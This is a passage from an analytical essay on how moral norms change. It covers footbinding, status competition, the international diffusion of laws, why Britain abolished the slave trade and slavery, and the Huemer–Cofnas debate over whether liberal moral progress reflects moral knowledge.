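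The issues in the experiment were unfamiliar, and most participants probably had weak opinions on them, so we shouldn't conclude that the parties could just as easily have swapped sides on abortion. Pure accident also wouldn't explain well why views changed over the long term in many countries at once, as in the changes that Strimling and colleagues partly predicted from the arguments on each side. But the experiment does give us reason to treat a person's agreement with their party as weak evidence that they have thought about the question. It may also help explain how Republicans' support for same-sex marriage could rise and then fall with that of their leaders.

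People particularly like to copy those who rank above them. According to Mackie, footbinding began among the women of the imperial palace. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upwards adopted it, then families one step below them, until it reached nearly everyone who could afford it. Women in higher-ranking families had smaller feet. Mackie compares this to an audience in which the front row stands up. The people behind must stand too, and they end up less comfortable with the same view.

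In the 2021 essay "Morality is Scary", Wei Dai argues that competition for status determines most people's morality. Dai draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which describes how people earn respect by displaying the virtues their group admires. On this view, few people apart from moral philosophers suspect that their values might be mistaken and try to correct them by reasoning. Dai was writing for researchers who want AI systems to act on human values, and worried that many of them had assumed everyone approaches morality as philosophers do.

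If Dai is right, a society could become steadily crueller while its members compete to be good. Someone who wants to look devout where everyone already fasts has to fast for longer or denounce a neighbour who doesn't, and the competition has no built-in limit.

The results of a status contest depend on what earns status. A town that admires people for keeping promises will probably have more kept promises. Scientists also compete for prestige, and they still learn a great deal because rivals can check their results. But moral views often can't be checked by anything like repeating an experiment, so the people who grant status may be as mistaken as the people competing for it.

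The evidence on misperceived norms is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Dai's claim, that status completely determines people's values. If it did, people would privately believe what their group rewards them for saying. But most of the men in Riyadh privately disagreed with what they took to be the public norm, and most of the Somali students opposed a practice that many of them intended to continue. People may hold different values from the ones they display, in which case private reflection could draw on the values they hold. Dai could reply that these people had absorbed the values of a different high-status group, such as educated foreigners, and a survey of private opinion can't rule that out.

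### Pressure between countries

Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon church for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States government pressed the church hard to give it up. In 1887 Congress dissolved the church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize much of its property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls the revelation convenient and notes that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The members changed their conduct under threat, and later generations came to believe in the new rule.

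The 1887 law also took the vote away from women in Utah, who had held it since 1870. Most people today would welcome one effect of the law and condemn the other, but the government imposed both in the same way. What the weaker side ends up believing depends on what the stronger side wanted. Forethought gives other examples of force changing beliefs, including religious conversion by conquest, the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War, and British pressure on other countries to give up the slave trade.

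Governments also copy each other to gain respect. Chinese opponents of footbinding argued that the custom made China look ridiculous abroad. More recently, many African governments have passed laws against genital cutting. *National Politics as International Process* argues that each law strengthens the impression of an international consensus, and that activists treat it as an invitation to work in the country that passed it. Each new law therefore makes the next more likely, even if the government that passed it was mainly responding to earlier ones. In 1996, Mackie found that national and international efforts to prohibit cutting had had no apparent effect on the practice, so the spread of these laws would have been a poor guide to what people did or believed.

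Women's suffrage spread in much the same way. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and more than twenty countries had followed by the end of 1920. In a 1997 study of 133 countries, Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan found that domestic conditions mattered more for the early adopters, while later governments were more influenced by what had become normal for a modern state.

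Compulsory sterilisation also looked like the future. Indiana passed the first law in 1907, allowing the state to sterilise people in institutions whom officials considered unfit to have children. About thirty other American states followed, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. Denmark, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Finland passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1935. Doctors and biologists supported the policy as applied science, and many reformers thought it kinder than locking people up for life. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany about 400,000.

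Some people campaigned for both women's suffrage and eugenic sterilisation. Nellie McClung and Emily Murphy helped women win the vote in the Canadian province of Alberta and later supported its 1928 sterilisation law. By 1935, each reform had spread to dozens of states and countries within a few decades, with respected supporters who called it progress. Knowing how many places had adopted each reform, and how quickly, would have done little to help an educated person at the time tell the good one from the bad one.

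Two other facts would have been more useful. Women had organised in large numbers to demand the vote, but asylum patients hadn't asked to be sterilised and had little chance to refuse. People with different assumptions had also resisted sterilisation laws. The Catholic Church condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930, few Catholic countries adopted it, and the British Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931. Neither fact would have settled the matter, since Catholic leaders had often opposed votes for women too.

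### When wide adoption counts for more

Widespread adoption of a reform is stronger evidence that the reform is good when more of the adopters judged it for themselves. Suppose a country that examines a reform for itself adopts it 60 per cent of the time if it is good and 40 per cent of the time if it is bad. Each such adoption multiplies the odds that the reform is good by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If five countries examine it separately and all adopt it, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6, and someone who began at 50 per cent confidence should end at 88 per cent. If only one country examines and adopts it and the other four copy that country, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5, and confidence should rise only to 60 per cent. Countries that examined the reform and rejected it are evidence against it, but they are easy to overlook because they passed no law.

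Adoption is therefore better evidence for a norm when it comes from societies that have different religions, interests and allies, and that had little to lose by refusing. The evidence is stronger still if the people the norm harms could object. For example, a vote on footbinding among parents in Tinghsien would have excluded the girls whose feet were bound.

The speed of a change can be evidence of what people thought beforehand. If a norm collapses within a few years without anyone being forced to abandon it, many people probably disliked it already. That makes it harder to defend the old norm as what people wanted, though they may have disliked it for bad reasons. A sudden change made under threat of losing one's property is almost no evidence that people disliked the old norm.

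Whether people keep a new norm after the pressure has gone is also evidence of its worth, but it is less conclusive than it seems, because coordination can keep a norm in place. Once natural feet were normal, a family that went back to foot-binding would have had trouble finding its daughter a husband, so marriage prospects sustained the new norm as they had the old one. Similarly, women who have the vote can use it to keep it. People who know both ways of living and can choose between them without losing much either way are better judges. A Hoklo family living among Hakka neighbours came close to having that choice, since its daughters could marry well with or without bound feet, and such families bound their daughters' feet less often.

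## Why Britain abolished the slave trade and slavery

Britain had to give up its own slave trade, the largest in the world, before it could press other countries to give up theirs. British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, according to figures in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023). Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery itself in 1833. Historians still disagree about why. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin cites economic factors, while Gelien Matthews stresses the revolutionary conduct of enslaved people.

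If Britons gave up slavery because they came to see that it was wrong, abolition is good evidence that history can improve values without anyone steering it, but it is hardly evidence at all if they did so because sugar had become unprofitable.

### From the first society to the 1833 Act

The Quakers, a Protestant sect opposed to violence, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, but Parliament dismissed the petition. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to campaign for abolition. Makovi (2018), in *Structural Avenues for Mobilization*, describes what followed. About a hundred petitions reached Parliament in 1788, including one from Manchester with nearly 11,000 signatures, equal to about a fifth of the town's population. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade by 1796, but the House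 of Lords put off a decision by asking for more evidence. The French Revolution then turned violent, slaves rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), and the campaign stalled for a decade. When Parliament finally banned the trade, no mass petition accompanied the bills.

Abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once ships stopped bringing new captives. It didn't, so from 1823 they campaigned for better treatment of slaves, and from 1830 for their freedom. A large revolt broke out in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32, and in 1832 the Reform Act gave more men the vote and new industrial towns their own seats. The Slavery Abolition Act followed in 1833. It covered about 800,000 people, most of whom had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government compensated the owners but not the slaves, paying £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's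 annual output.

### Was slavery already failing?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). British planters in the Caribbean sold their sugar in a protected home market. Williams argued that as British industry grew and rivals such as Brazil produced more sugar, the protected colonies became a burden, and capitalists who had once profited from the colonies turned against them. On this view, the moral campaign succeeded because it suited people who had other reasons to end slavery.

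Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was thriving and that Britain abolished it against its own economic interest. In 1805 Britain's Caribbean colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim that profits were falling, but that his point about the rise of free-market ideas has held up better. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

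Owners outside the Caribbean also kept treating slaves as a good investment. In the Cape Colony in southern Africa, the ban on imports drove slave prices up. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, finds from the colony's tax records that households kept acquiring slaves for decades after 1807 because slaves held their value as capital.

A weaker version of Williams's theory is consistent with these findings. Suppose income from slavery rises from 5 to 6 while a country's total income rises from 100 to 200. The planters are richer, but slavery's share of the economy has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent, and fewer people have a reason to defend it. That could explain why resistance to abolition weakened, but not why hundreds of thousands of people with no stake in sugar signed petitions against the trade.

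### A dislike that few people acted on

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown begins his own explanation by observing that people had long disapproved of slavery. Roman lawyers held that it violated natural law, even though every nation practised it. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But before the eighteenth century, critics attacked particular practices in particular places, and no one who wasn't enslaved organised to end slavery everywhere.

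In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown compares this with how people now regard eating meat. Many are uncomfortable knowing that the animals suffer, but eat them anyway because everyone does. Moral argument theory is compatible with such cases, since even a very one-sided argument changes few minds while hardly anyone is having it. That leaves the question of why Britons began to argue about slavery in the 1780s.

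Brown thinks the American Revolution created the conditions for abolition. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for buying the slaves. Each side wanted to embarrass the other, but together they turned slavery into a political question. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the nation was still virtuous. Evangelicals could use the cause to make piety fashionable, and Quakers to reinforce what set them apart. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's most important organiser, was in his twenties and hoped to make his name by it.

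Ideas changed too. One old defence of slavery was that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives, but by the mid-eighteenth century many people found this ridiculous. Writers had also begun to treat strong feeling as a virtue. Brown now gives such changes more weight than he did in his book.

He told 80,000 Hours that for most supporters the cause was "in some ways costless". Someone in Nottingham could sign a petition and feel righteous without giving up anything. Parliament was the obstacle, and it gave way when politics shifted for unrelated reasons. A government formed in 1806, which lasted only about a year, happened to contain several long-standing opponents of the slave trade, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree on. The Reform Act of 1832 also weakened the planters' allies in Parliament, though the reformers had other aims.

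This account explains the timing well without assuming that abolitionists were insincere. But it makes the process look less reliable, because people acted on a sound moral belief once doing so became useful, and in other circumstances it might have been just as useful to campaign for something terrible.

### Coal, water mills and petitions

Brown says less about why some towns petitioned much more than others. Figueroa and Fouka studied this using 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery, sent to Parliament in 14 campaign years between 1788 and 1833. They matched the petitions to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales to see whether petitioning grew faster where industry grew faster.

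No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitutes. Coal powered much of the new industry, so they measured how much of each parish lay over coal-bearing rock and multiplied this by England's coal consumption in each year. Water powered the early textile mills, so they also counted each parish's water mills in the fifteenth century and multiplied the logarithm of that number by national industrial output. Their main equation is:

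log(1 + petitions) = β × (local suitability for industry) × (national industrial growth) + parish constant + year constant + error

The parish constant accounts for lasting differences between places, such as distance from London, and the year constant accounts for anything that raised petitioning everywhere, such as a national campaign. β was positive for both measures, which means that petitioning rose more in places suited to industry as Britain industrialised. Over the whole period, petitions increased by about 19 per cent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and by about 21 per cent more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none. The estimates shrank but remained clear after Figueroa and Fouka allowed for differences in soil, terrain, location and the number of Quaker meeting houses.

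Medieval millers may have chosen places that were already unusual, so Figueroa and Fouka used river flow and the steepness of the land to predict where mills would stand. With this method, the estimated effect was about twenty times as large. They suggest that many early mills stood in rich areas with conservative landowners, which would have hidden part of the effect. That may be right, but such a large increase is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than any particular figure.

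Industrialising parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but they did not send more petitions defending slavery. So they weren't simply petitioning more about everything.

### Who signed in Manchester

A fire destroyed most of Parliament's old petitions in 1834, but one that Manchester sent to the House of Lords in 1806 survives, with 2,348 signatures. Local historians had used trade directories to identify the occupations of 281 signers. Figueroa and Fouka found 43 manufacturers and 42 textile workers among them, although the town had far more textile workers than manufacturers. The manufacturers also signed earlier, on page 3 of the roll on average, compared with page 5 for people in other known occupations. The researchers take this as a sign that industrialists led the campaign.

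Makovi studied the same petition and found no clear pattern by occupation. The signatories clustered around churches, inns and taverns, where people met and talked politics. The disagreement may come partly from the directories, which probably listed factory owners more completely than weavers. We know the occupations of only about one signatory in eight, and important people may have signed first because organisers wanted their names at the top. The two studies agree more closely on the national campaign, since Makovi also found that industrialisation made a town more likely to petition and that this effect grew over time.

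Records from the start of the movement support the claim about manufacturers independently of the Manchester roll. Of 3,463 prominent men with entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, 162 subscribed to the 1787 society. Being a Quaker was the best predictor of membership, followed by having manufacturing interests. Manufacturers also tended to give more money.

### Interests and values in Parliament

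The 1833 bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Figueroa and Fouka used votes on its terms. They counted an MP as anti-slavery if he voted at least once for less compensation to owners or a shorter apprenticeship. About 72 per cent of the 25 industrialist MPs did so, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. The table shows how each group differed after the researchers allowed for party, religion, education and constituency, and what they found in the groups' speeches.

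| Group of MPs | Share linked to slave ownership | Difference in chance of an anti-slavery vote | Moral language in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% | +27 points | More about harm and fairness |
| Merchants | 30% | −2 points (not significant) | No clear difference |
| Gentry | 15% | −1 point (not significant) | No clear difference |
| Aristocrats | about 7% | −10 points (not significant) | More about loyalty and authority |
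| Slave owners | 100% | −21 points | No clear difference |

Aristocrats seem to have been less willing than merchants to vote against slavery, even though far fewer of them had links to it. If money were all that mattered, the opposite should have been true, and Figueroa and Fouka attribute the difference to aristocrats' values. But the estimate for aristocrats is so uncertain that the result could be due to chance. The evidence that money mattered is firmer, since MPs who owned slaves clearly voted differently from other MPs.

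The researchers measured values by counting words in 7,798 parliamentary speeches. They subtracted words about loyalty and authority from words about harm and fairness, and called the result universalism, meaning concern for others that doesn't fade much with social distance. Industrialists scored higher even when the researchers left out debates on slavery, so the industrialists weren't just choosing language to suit that subject.

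The difference in wording is much weaker evidence than the industrialists' votes, however, because it was tiny and the words fit the label imperfectly. It roughly halved when the researchers compared speeches within the same debate, and could then have been due to chance. Industrialists used "cruel" and "suffer" unusually often, but "justice" and "injustice" were among the words they used least compared with other MPs.

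Figueroa and Fouka found little evidence that industrialists expected to profit from abolition. Support for free trade didn't explain MPs' votes, and textile manufacturers voted much like other industrialists. Those manufacturers had little to fear from the bill, because by then most of their cotton came from slave plantations in the United States, which the bill didn't cover.

### Power can shift without anyone changing their mind

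Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already had universalist values and little stake in slavery. In their model, a group joins the campaign if:

v > y + c / (p₁ − p₀)

Here v is how much the group values abolition, y is the income it would lose, and c is what campaigning costs it. The chance of success is p₁ if the group joins and p₀ if it doesn't. Suppose v is 10, y is 2 and c is 1. If the group is so weak that joining raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 / 0.05, or 22, and the group doesn't join. If it grows rich enough to raise the chance by 20 points, the right-hand side falls to 7 and the group joins, even though its values haven't changed.

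Each group that joined made campaigning easier for the next. The Quakers joined first because they cared most, followed by the industrialists and then much of the middle class. In 1833 about one in five British men over 15 signed a petition against slavery.

Brown is sceptical of economic explanations of abolition, but he told 80,000 Hours that if he had to defend one, he would look to people rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. In this explanation, wealth changes whose values influence politics, whereas modernisation theory holds that it changes what people value.

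A process like this improves a society only if the people gaining power have better values than those losing it. In the American South, the same growth of the cotton industry enriched slaveholders and made them more determined to keep slavery. The British campaigners' concern for strangers was also limited. William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, once hosted a dinner for an African and Asian society and seated the guests of colour behind a screen. Brown says that abolitionists rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted.

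### How revolts changed the price of slavery

Clarkson described the anti-slavery movement as a river of ideas that swelled into a torrent. He credited thinkers and campaigners in Europe and North America, as Marques explains in *Who Abolished Slavery?*. Meanwhile, enslaved people had been freeing themselves. *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (Legal History Blog, 2025) reports that most people of colour in Britain were already free by the 1770s, many because they had escaped.

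*Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) argues that revolts in the Caribbean changed votes in London. Many slave owners lived in Britain and held slaves as an investment. A revolt destroyed buildings and machinery, raised spending on soldiers and police, and made another revolt seem more likely. In Jamaica, the price of slaves fell after a large revolt. An owner who had opposed abolition might then prefer a government payment to keeping an asset that was losing value and hard to sell.

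To test this, Leon-Ablan counted the people in each of 192 English and Welsh borough constituencies who owned slaves in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832. Constituencies with more of these owners were more likely to have an MP who voted with the abolitionists in 1833. If the revolts caused the whole difference, they moved about 37 to 43 constituencies to the abolitionist side. Candidates who had publicly promised to support abolition did no better than usual in these places, but many MPs who had promised nothing voted for it once elected. Leon-Ablan takes this as a sign that owners pressed their MPs in private.

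As a check, the study looked at owners in three colonies without large revolts in those years. As expected, it found no statistically significant effect for any of them. But the estimate for St Vincent was slightly larger than the one for Jamaica, and it wasn't significant only because it was less precise, so the check doesn't show that revolts made the difference.

A harder problem is that the votes concerned compensation and apprenticeship, and the abolitionist side generally wanted owners to receive less money or fewer years of labour. An owner hoping for generous compensation therefore had reason to want his MP to vote against the abolitionists. Constituents in towns with ties to Jamaica may instead have turned against slavery because they followed news of the revolt and its brutal suppression more closely than other people.

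The revolts probably still mattered, because they made slavery more expensive to maintain and disproved the claim that slaves were content. Compensation also made it easier for owners to give way. According to *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the *American Historical Review*, the 1833 Act settled a long dispute over whether enslaved people were private property or subjects of the king with a claim to legal protection. Parliament treated them as subjects from then on, although it compensated their owners as if they had been property.

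### What Britain spent on ending the trade abroad

After 1807 the Royal Navy began to stop other countries' slave ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on this campaign, which peaked around 1850, when it occupied more than 14 per cent of the fleet. The navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell much further after Brazil, the biggest remaining buyer, passed a law against it in 1850.

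Brazil acted under British pressure. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, records that a British squadron seized slave ships in Brazilian waters that same year. In 1851 Britain captured Lagos, the last major slaving port in West Africa, and annexed it ten years later. European governments later used the fight against slavery to justify conquering much of Africa.

The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that opposing slavery cost Britain about 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They included the payment to slave owners, the naval campaign, lost trade and higher sugar prices. Over those sixty years, the total was slightly more than one year's national income.

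People who signed petitions against the slave trade gave up little individually, but the cause was expensive for the country, and Britons might have dropped it once they saw how much it cost. Some MPs tried to end the naval patrols against the slave trade in 1850, but the Commons voted them down. Gwee and Tan found that ideology best explained MPs' support for the patrols. Britain did have some interest in the patrols, because its planters could no longer import slaves and would have suffered if foreign rivals went on doing so. Even so, decades of spending are better evidence of conviction than the petitions.

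### The places that acted first

Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Several places turned against slavery or the slave trade before Parliament did, and they are the best test of whether abolition depended on Britain.

| Place | What happened | How independent it was of Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A law of 1780 freed slaves' future children after long service | Came before the British society, but grew out of the same revolution and the same Quaker network |
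| Massachusetts | Courts ended slavery in the 1780s | Also followed the American Revolution |
| Denmark | The Crown announced in 1792 that its slave trade would end in 1803 | Officials expected Britain to act soon |
| Haiti | Slaves rose in 1791, won their freedom and founded a state in 1804 | Owed nothing to British pressure |

Haiti is the clearest exception to Brown's claim, and British troops spent several years there trying to restore slavery. The northern American states are also exceptions, though Brown thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding even without the American Revolution. But most of the four cases came out of the same Atlantic world in the same twenty years, and people in each place knew about the others, so they weren't four separate discoveries that slavery was wrong. Later cases are harder still to separate from Britain. The ruler of Tunis abolished slavery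 in 1846 and defended the decision with Islamic arguments, but he was also well informed about British abolition.

Early abolition didn't always last or reduce slavery overall. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. When Haiti's sugar plantations collapsed, planters in Cuba expanded theirs and imported 325,000 slaves between 1790 and 1825.

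### Would slavery have ended anyway?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone differently if earlier events had been different. He gives much of the credit to a small group of Quaker activists. The book relies heavily on Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy points out that MacAskill thinks the outcome depended on what activists chose to do, while Brown thinks it depended on the unusual situation after the American war.

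Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill's story leaves out most of the ways slavery ended, including revolution, war and buying out the owners, and neglects the many cultures that did without slavery. If Schliesser is right, abolition depended less on a few Quakers than MacAskill thinks, because slave revolts and wars could also have brought it about.

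Brown gives different answers to different questions about how likely these changes were. He told 80,000 Hours that, given the world of the eighteenth century, the changes that followed were "very unlikely". He said the least likely step was the creation of a movement at all. Once one existed, its success became "far more likely", because its members could keep trying until a friendly government took power. In the *Asterisk* interview, Brown is more guarded about today's worldwide rejection of slavery. He says it wasn't inevitable, but he isn't calling it "unlikely or highly contingent".

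Many readers of MacAskill's book thought that slavery would have ended sooner or later. A common argument is that forced labour would have become too inefficient for an industrial economy. Brown, who discussed this argument with 80,000 Hours, rejects it because slaves did much of the Roman Empire's administrative work, and people have also kept slaves for sex, household service and display. Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work in its factories and on its farms, so industry and mass education don't necessarily prevent slavery.

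The timing is a better argument for a link between industrialisation and abolition. It would be a strange coincidence if the first mass movement against slavery had arisen in the first industrial country for unrelated reasons, though Brown thinks historians haven't settled whether the two are connected. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested checking whether movements for similar causes arose at the same time, which would point to a shared cause. The petitions Figueroa and Fouka studied partly support this, since industrialising parishes also asked for wider voting rights and religious equality. Brown replied that the anti-slavery campaign helped start the women's rights movement, so similar causes can also advance together because one led to another.

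Part of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether slavery would ever have ended, whether it would have ended by 1900, and whether it would have ended the way it did. Suppose that each decade from 1780 onwards had the same chance of producing a movement strong enough to end legal slavery across most of the world.

| Chance per decade | Abolition by 1900 | By 2000 | By 2500 |
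|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 49% | 89% |
| 10% | 72% | 90% | over 99.9% |

These chances are invented, but they show how someone can think abolition was unlikely in the nineteenth century and still expect it eventually. Eventual abolition does seem likely, because slaves always had a reason to resist, many free people already felt that slavery was wrong, and there were several ways to end it. But the table leaves out the possibility that the chance falls or that slavery returns. Slaveholding states with modern weapons and police might have made revolt hopeless, and Napoleon showed that a government could bring slavery back.

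Abolition by 1900 is much less certain. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. It remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888, even though Britain, with the world's strongest navy, was pressing for abolition. Without that pressure, slavery could easily have lasted another generation or two in both places. But the northern American states had begun to act against slavery before Britain did, and their conflict with the South might have led to war anyway.

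Abolition was unlikely to happen the way it did. The leading slave-trading power had to turn against the trade at its height, pay off its slave owners without a civil war, and spend decades forcing other countries to follow. If William Pitt had lived past 1806, the 1807 ban on the slave trade could have come years later, and so could the 1833 act abolishing slavery if the Reform Act had failed in 1832. Delay would have meant more years in slavery. Someone born into slavery in Jamaica in 1820 was free by 18, while someone born into slavery in Brazil that year might have waited until 68.

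## Whether the causes of liberal values discredit them

Politics, industry and slave revolts help to explain why Britain abolished slavery when it did. But slavery is now illegal in every country, and Michael Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if each country had abolished it for its own separate reasons. He thinks it would be even stranger if unrelated causes had also given women the vote, ended judicial torture and made conquest shameful in the same few centuries. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he proposes the simpler explanation that the old practices were wrong and people gradually found this out.

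Huemer's opponents favour debunking explanations, according to which people would hold their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. For example, parents may believe they have strong duties to their own children because ancestors who believed this left more descendants. If every moral belief has a cause of that kind, we have no reason to think we know any moral truths, even if there are some.

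### Huemer's argument

By liberalism, Huemer means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Values have moved in a liberal direction on many issues, in nearly every country, for centuries.
2. If liberal values are true and people can slowly learn moral truths, we would expect this movement.
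3. If people can't learn moral truths, we would not expect it, because neither biology nor chance changes in culture would produce it.
4. So the best explanation is that people have been learning that liberal values are true.
5. So there are moral truths, and we know some of them.

The long historical record supports the first premise better than recent surveys do. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and by Huemer's count about half now are. But surveys show that countries have moved apart on most of the values pollsters have tracked since 1981.

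To rule out a biological explanation, Huemer considers when liberal values might have helped people leave more descendants. If they always did, they should have spread during the hundreds of thousands of years before writing. If they never did, biology might explain the old values but not the new ones. If they began to help only recently, genes still couldn't have changed fast enough. American segregation laws, for example, didn't end in the 1960s because racists had stopped having children. Culture can change that quickly, but random cultural changes would have taken different societies in different directions.

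Huemer also explains how a society could learn. Few people can see far beyond the beliefs they grew up with, but some can see a little further than their neighbours. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, the next generation of reformers could extend it. Huemer thinks reformers usually win because they are less biased than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

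The influence of educated people will also spread any mistake they share, which is a reason to distrust this mechanism. In the early twentieth century, the supporters of compulsory sterilisation included doctors, biologists and prominent reformers, and they too thought they were seeing past the prejudices of their time.

A belief in moral truth also doesn't predict a liberal trend unless liberal values are the true ones. Someone who thought moral truth consisted of God's commands would have expected the world to become more devout. Huemer considers liberalism a likely candidate partly because its commitments to equality, dignity and non-violence fit together. But rank, obedience and honour fit together too. If the world had spent three centuries converging on those, a philosopher could have argued in the same way that they were correct.

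### Self-interest, empathy and peace

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that we would expect a liberal trend even without moral knowledge. He starts much earlier than Huemer, with the nomadic foraging that humans lived by for most of their history. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, men share the meat of large animals and refuse to take orders from other men. Cofnas infers that early humans overthrew dominant males like those of chimpanzees and then kept anyone else from taking their place. Farming brought back hierarchy about 10,000 years ago, because large populations needed leaders, and because organised armies could destroy or absorb the foragers. On this account, the modern trend is partly a return to an older equality.

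Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or sent to die, so they push for better treatment when they have the power to get it. Their success encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which declared all men "born free and equal". She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman, and they later executed her. Cofnas asks why, if the revolutionaries had discovered a truth about human equality, they failed to notice that it applied to women.

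States reduce killing by punishing it, which doesn't require anyone to learn that murder is wrong. In one comparison, 2.7 per cent of Inca, Aztec and Maya skeletons showed signs of violent injury, against 13.4 per cent of skeletons from Native American hunter-gatherers. As violence becomes rarer, people find it more upsetting, and those who feel safe can more easily sympathise with strangers. Cofnas thinks empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate with allies, so he doesn't count it as a way of detecting moral truth.

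This account explains where liberal concern tends to stop. Citizens of rich countries mostly accept that everyone in their own society has equal rights, but few want to share their country's resources equally with foreigners. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 per cent thought it spent too little. Aid was less than 1 per cent of the federal budget at the time. We would expect this pattern if people gained rights by demanding them from their own rulers. Huemer can reply that learning is slow and that people once thought it glorious to enslave foreigners.

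Self-interest doesn't explain why hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against a slave trade that did them no harm, or why people worry about animals. Cofnas relies on empathy to explain those cases. But the evolutionary account explains why people can feel sympathy, not why they extended it to strangers when they did. Peace and prosperity may explain the extension. Reasoning may also have contributed, which would leave some room for Huemer's argument.

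The strength of Cofnas's objection depends on how likely the liberal trend would have been without moral knowledge. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that people have been learning moral truths, and thinks that a liberal trend would be 60 per cent likely if they had and 10 per cent likely if they hadn't. Seeing the trend should raise their confidence to 86 per cent. If Cofnas persuades them that the trend was 50 per cent likely even without moral learning, their confidence should rise only to 55 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how Cofnas can weaken the argument without disproving moral realism. He claims only that convergence on liberal values supports neither side.

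### Whether self-interest leads to liberalism by a rational path

Cofnas treats self-interest as unrelated to moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that this depends on what moral truth is. If it is independent of what people want, as Huemer thinks, then Cofnas's explanation does remove the need to appeal to it. But philosophers since Hobbes have held that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their ends while living together. On that view, people who move from self-interest to liberalism may be discovering what morality requires.

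In David Gauthier's version of the reasoning, people compete for scarce goods, and trade makes them better off but also harms others, for example through pollution. Everyone can gain from agreeing on rules to deal with that harm. People will freely accept the rules only if the rules treat them fairly, so a rational person has reason to become someone who treats others as equals. Arvan's own version starts from uncertainty about the future. Nobody knows what their later self will need or regret, and people who lie, steal and betray others often end up ruined, so it is prudent to treat others fairly.

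Researchers could test these theories. If Gauthier is right, for example, fair rules should spread fastest where people most need each other's willing cooperation.

The theory's weak point is its reliance on "the long run". Arvan argues that oppression eventually provokes revolt, so oppressors also have an interest in reform. But a Jamaican planter who died rich in 1750 lost nothing from a revolt in 1831. Arvan concedes that some kings and slaveholders may benefit from injustice all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone. Most people would say the planter acted wrongly even though he never suffered for it. The theory also gives little protection to pigs or people born in 2200, who can't bargain or rebel, unless people who can do these things already care about them.

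Part of Arvan's reply works without the theory that morality is enlightened self-interest. Slaves' suffering made them escape and revolt, which made slavery more expensive to maintain. If that suffering was also largely why slavery was wrong, then what made slavery wrong helped to end it, even if everyone involved was pursuing their own interests.

### Causes that societies share

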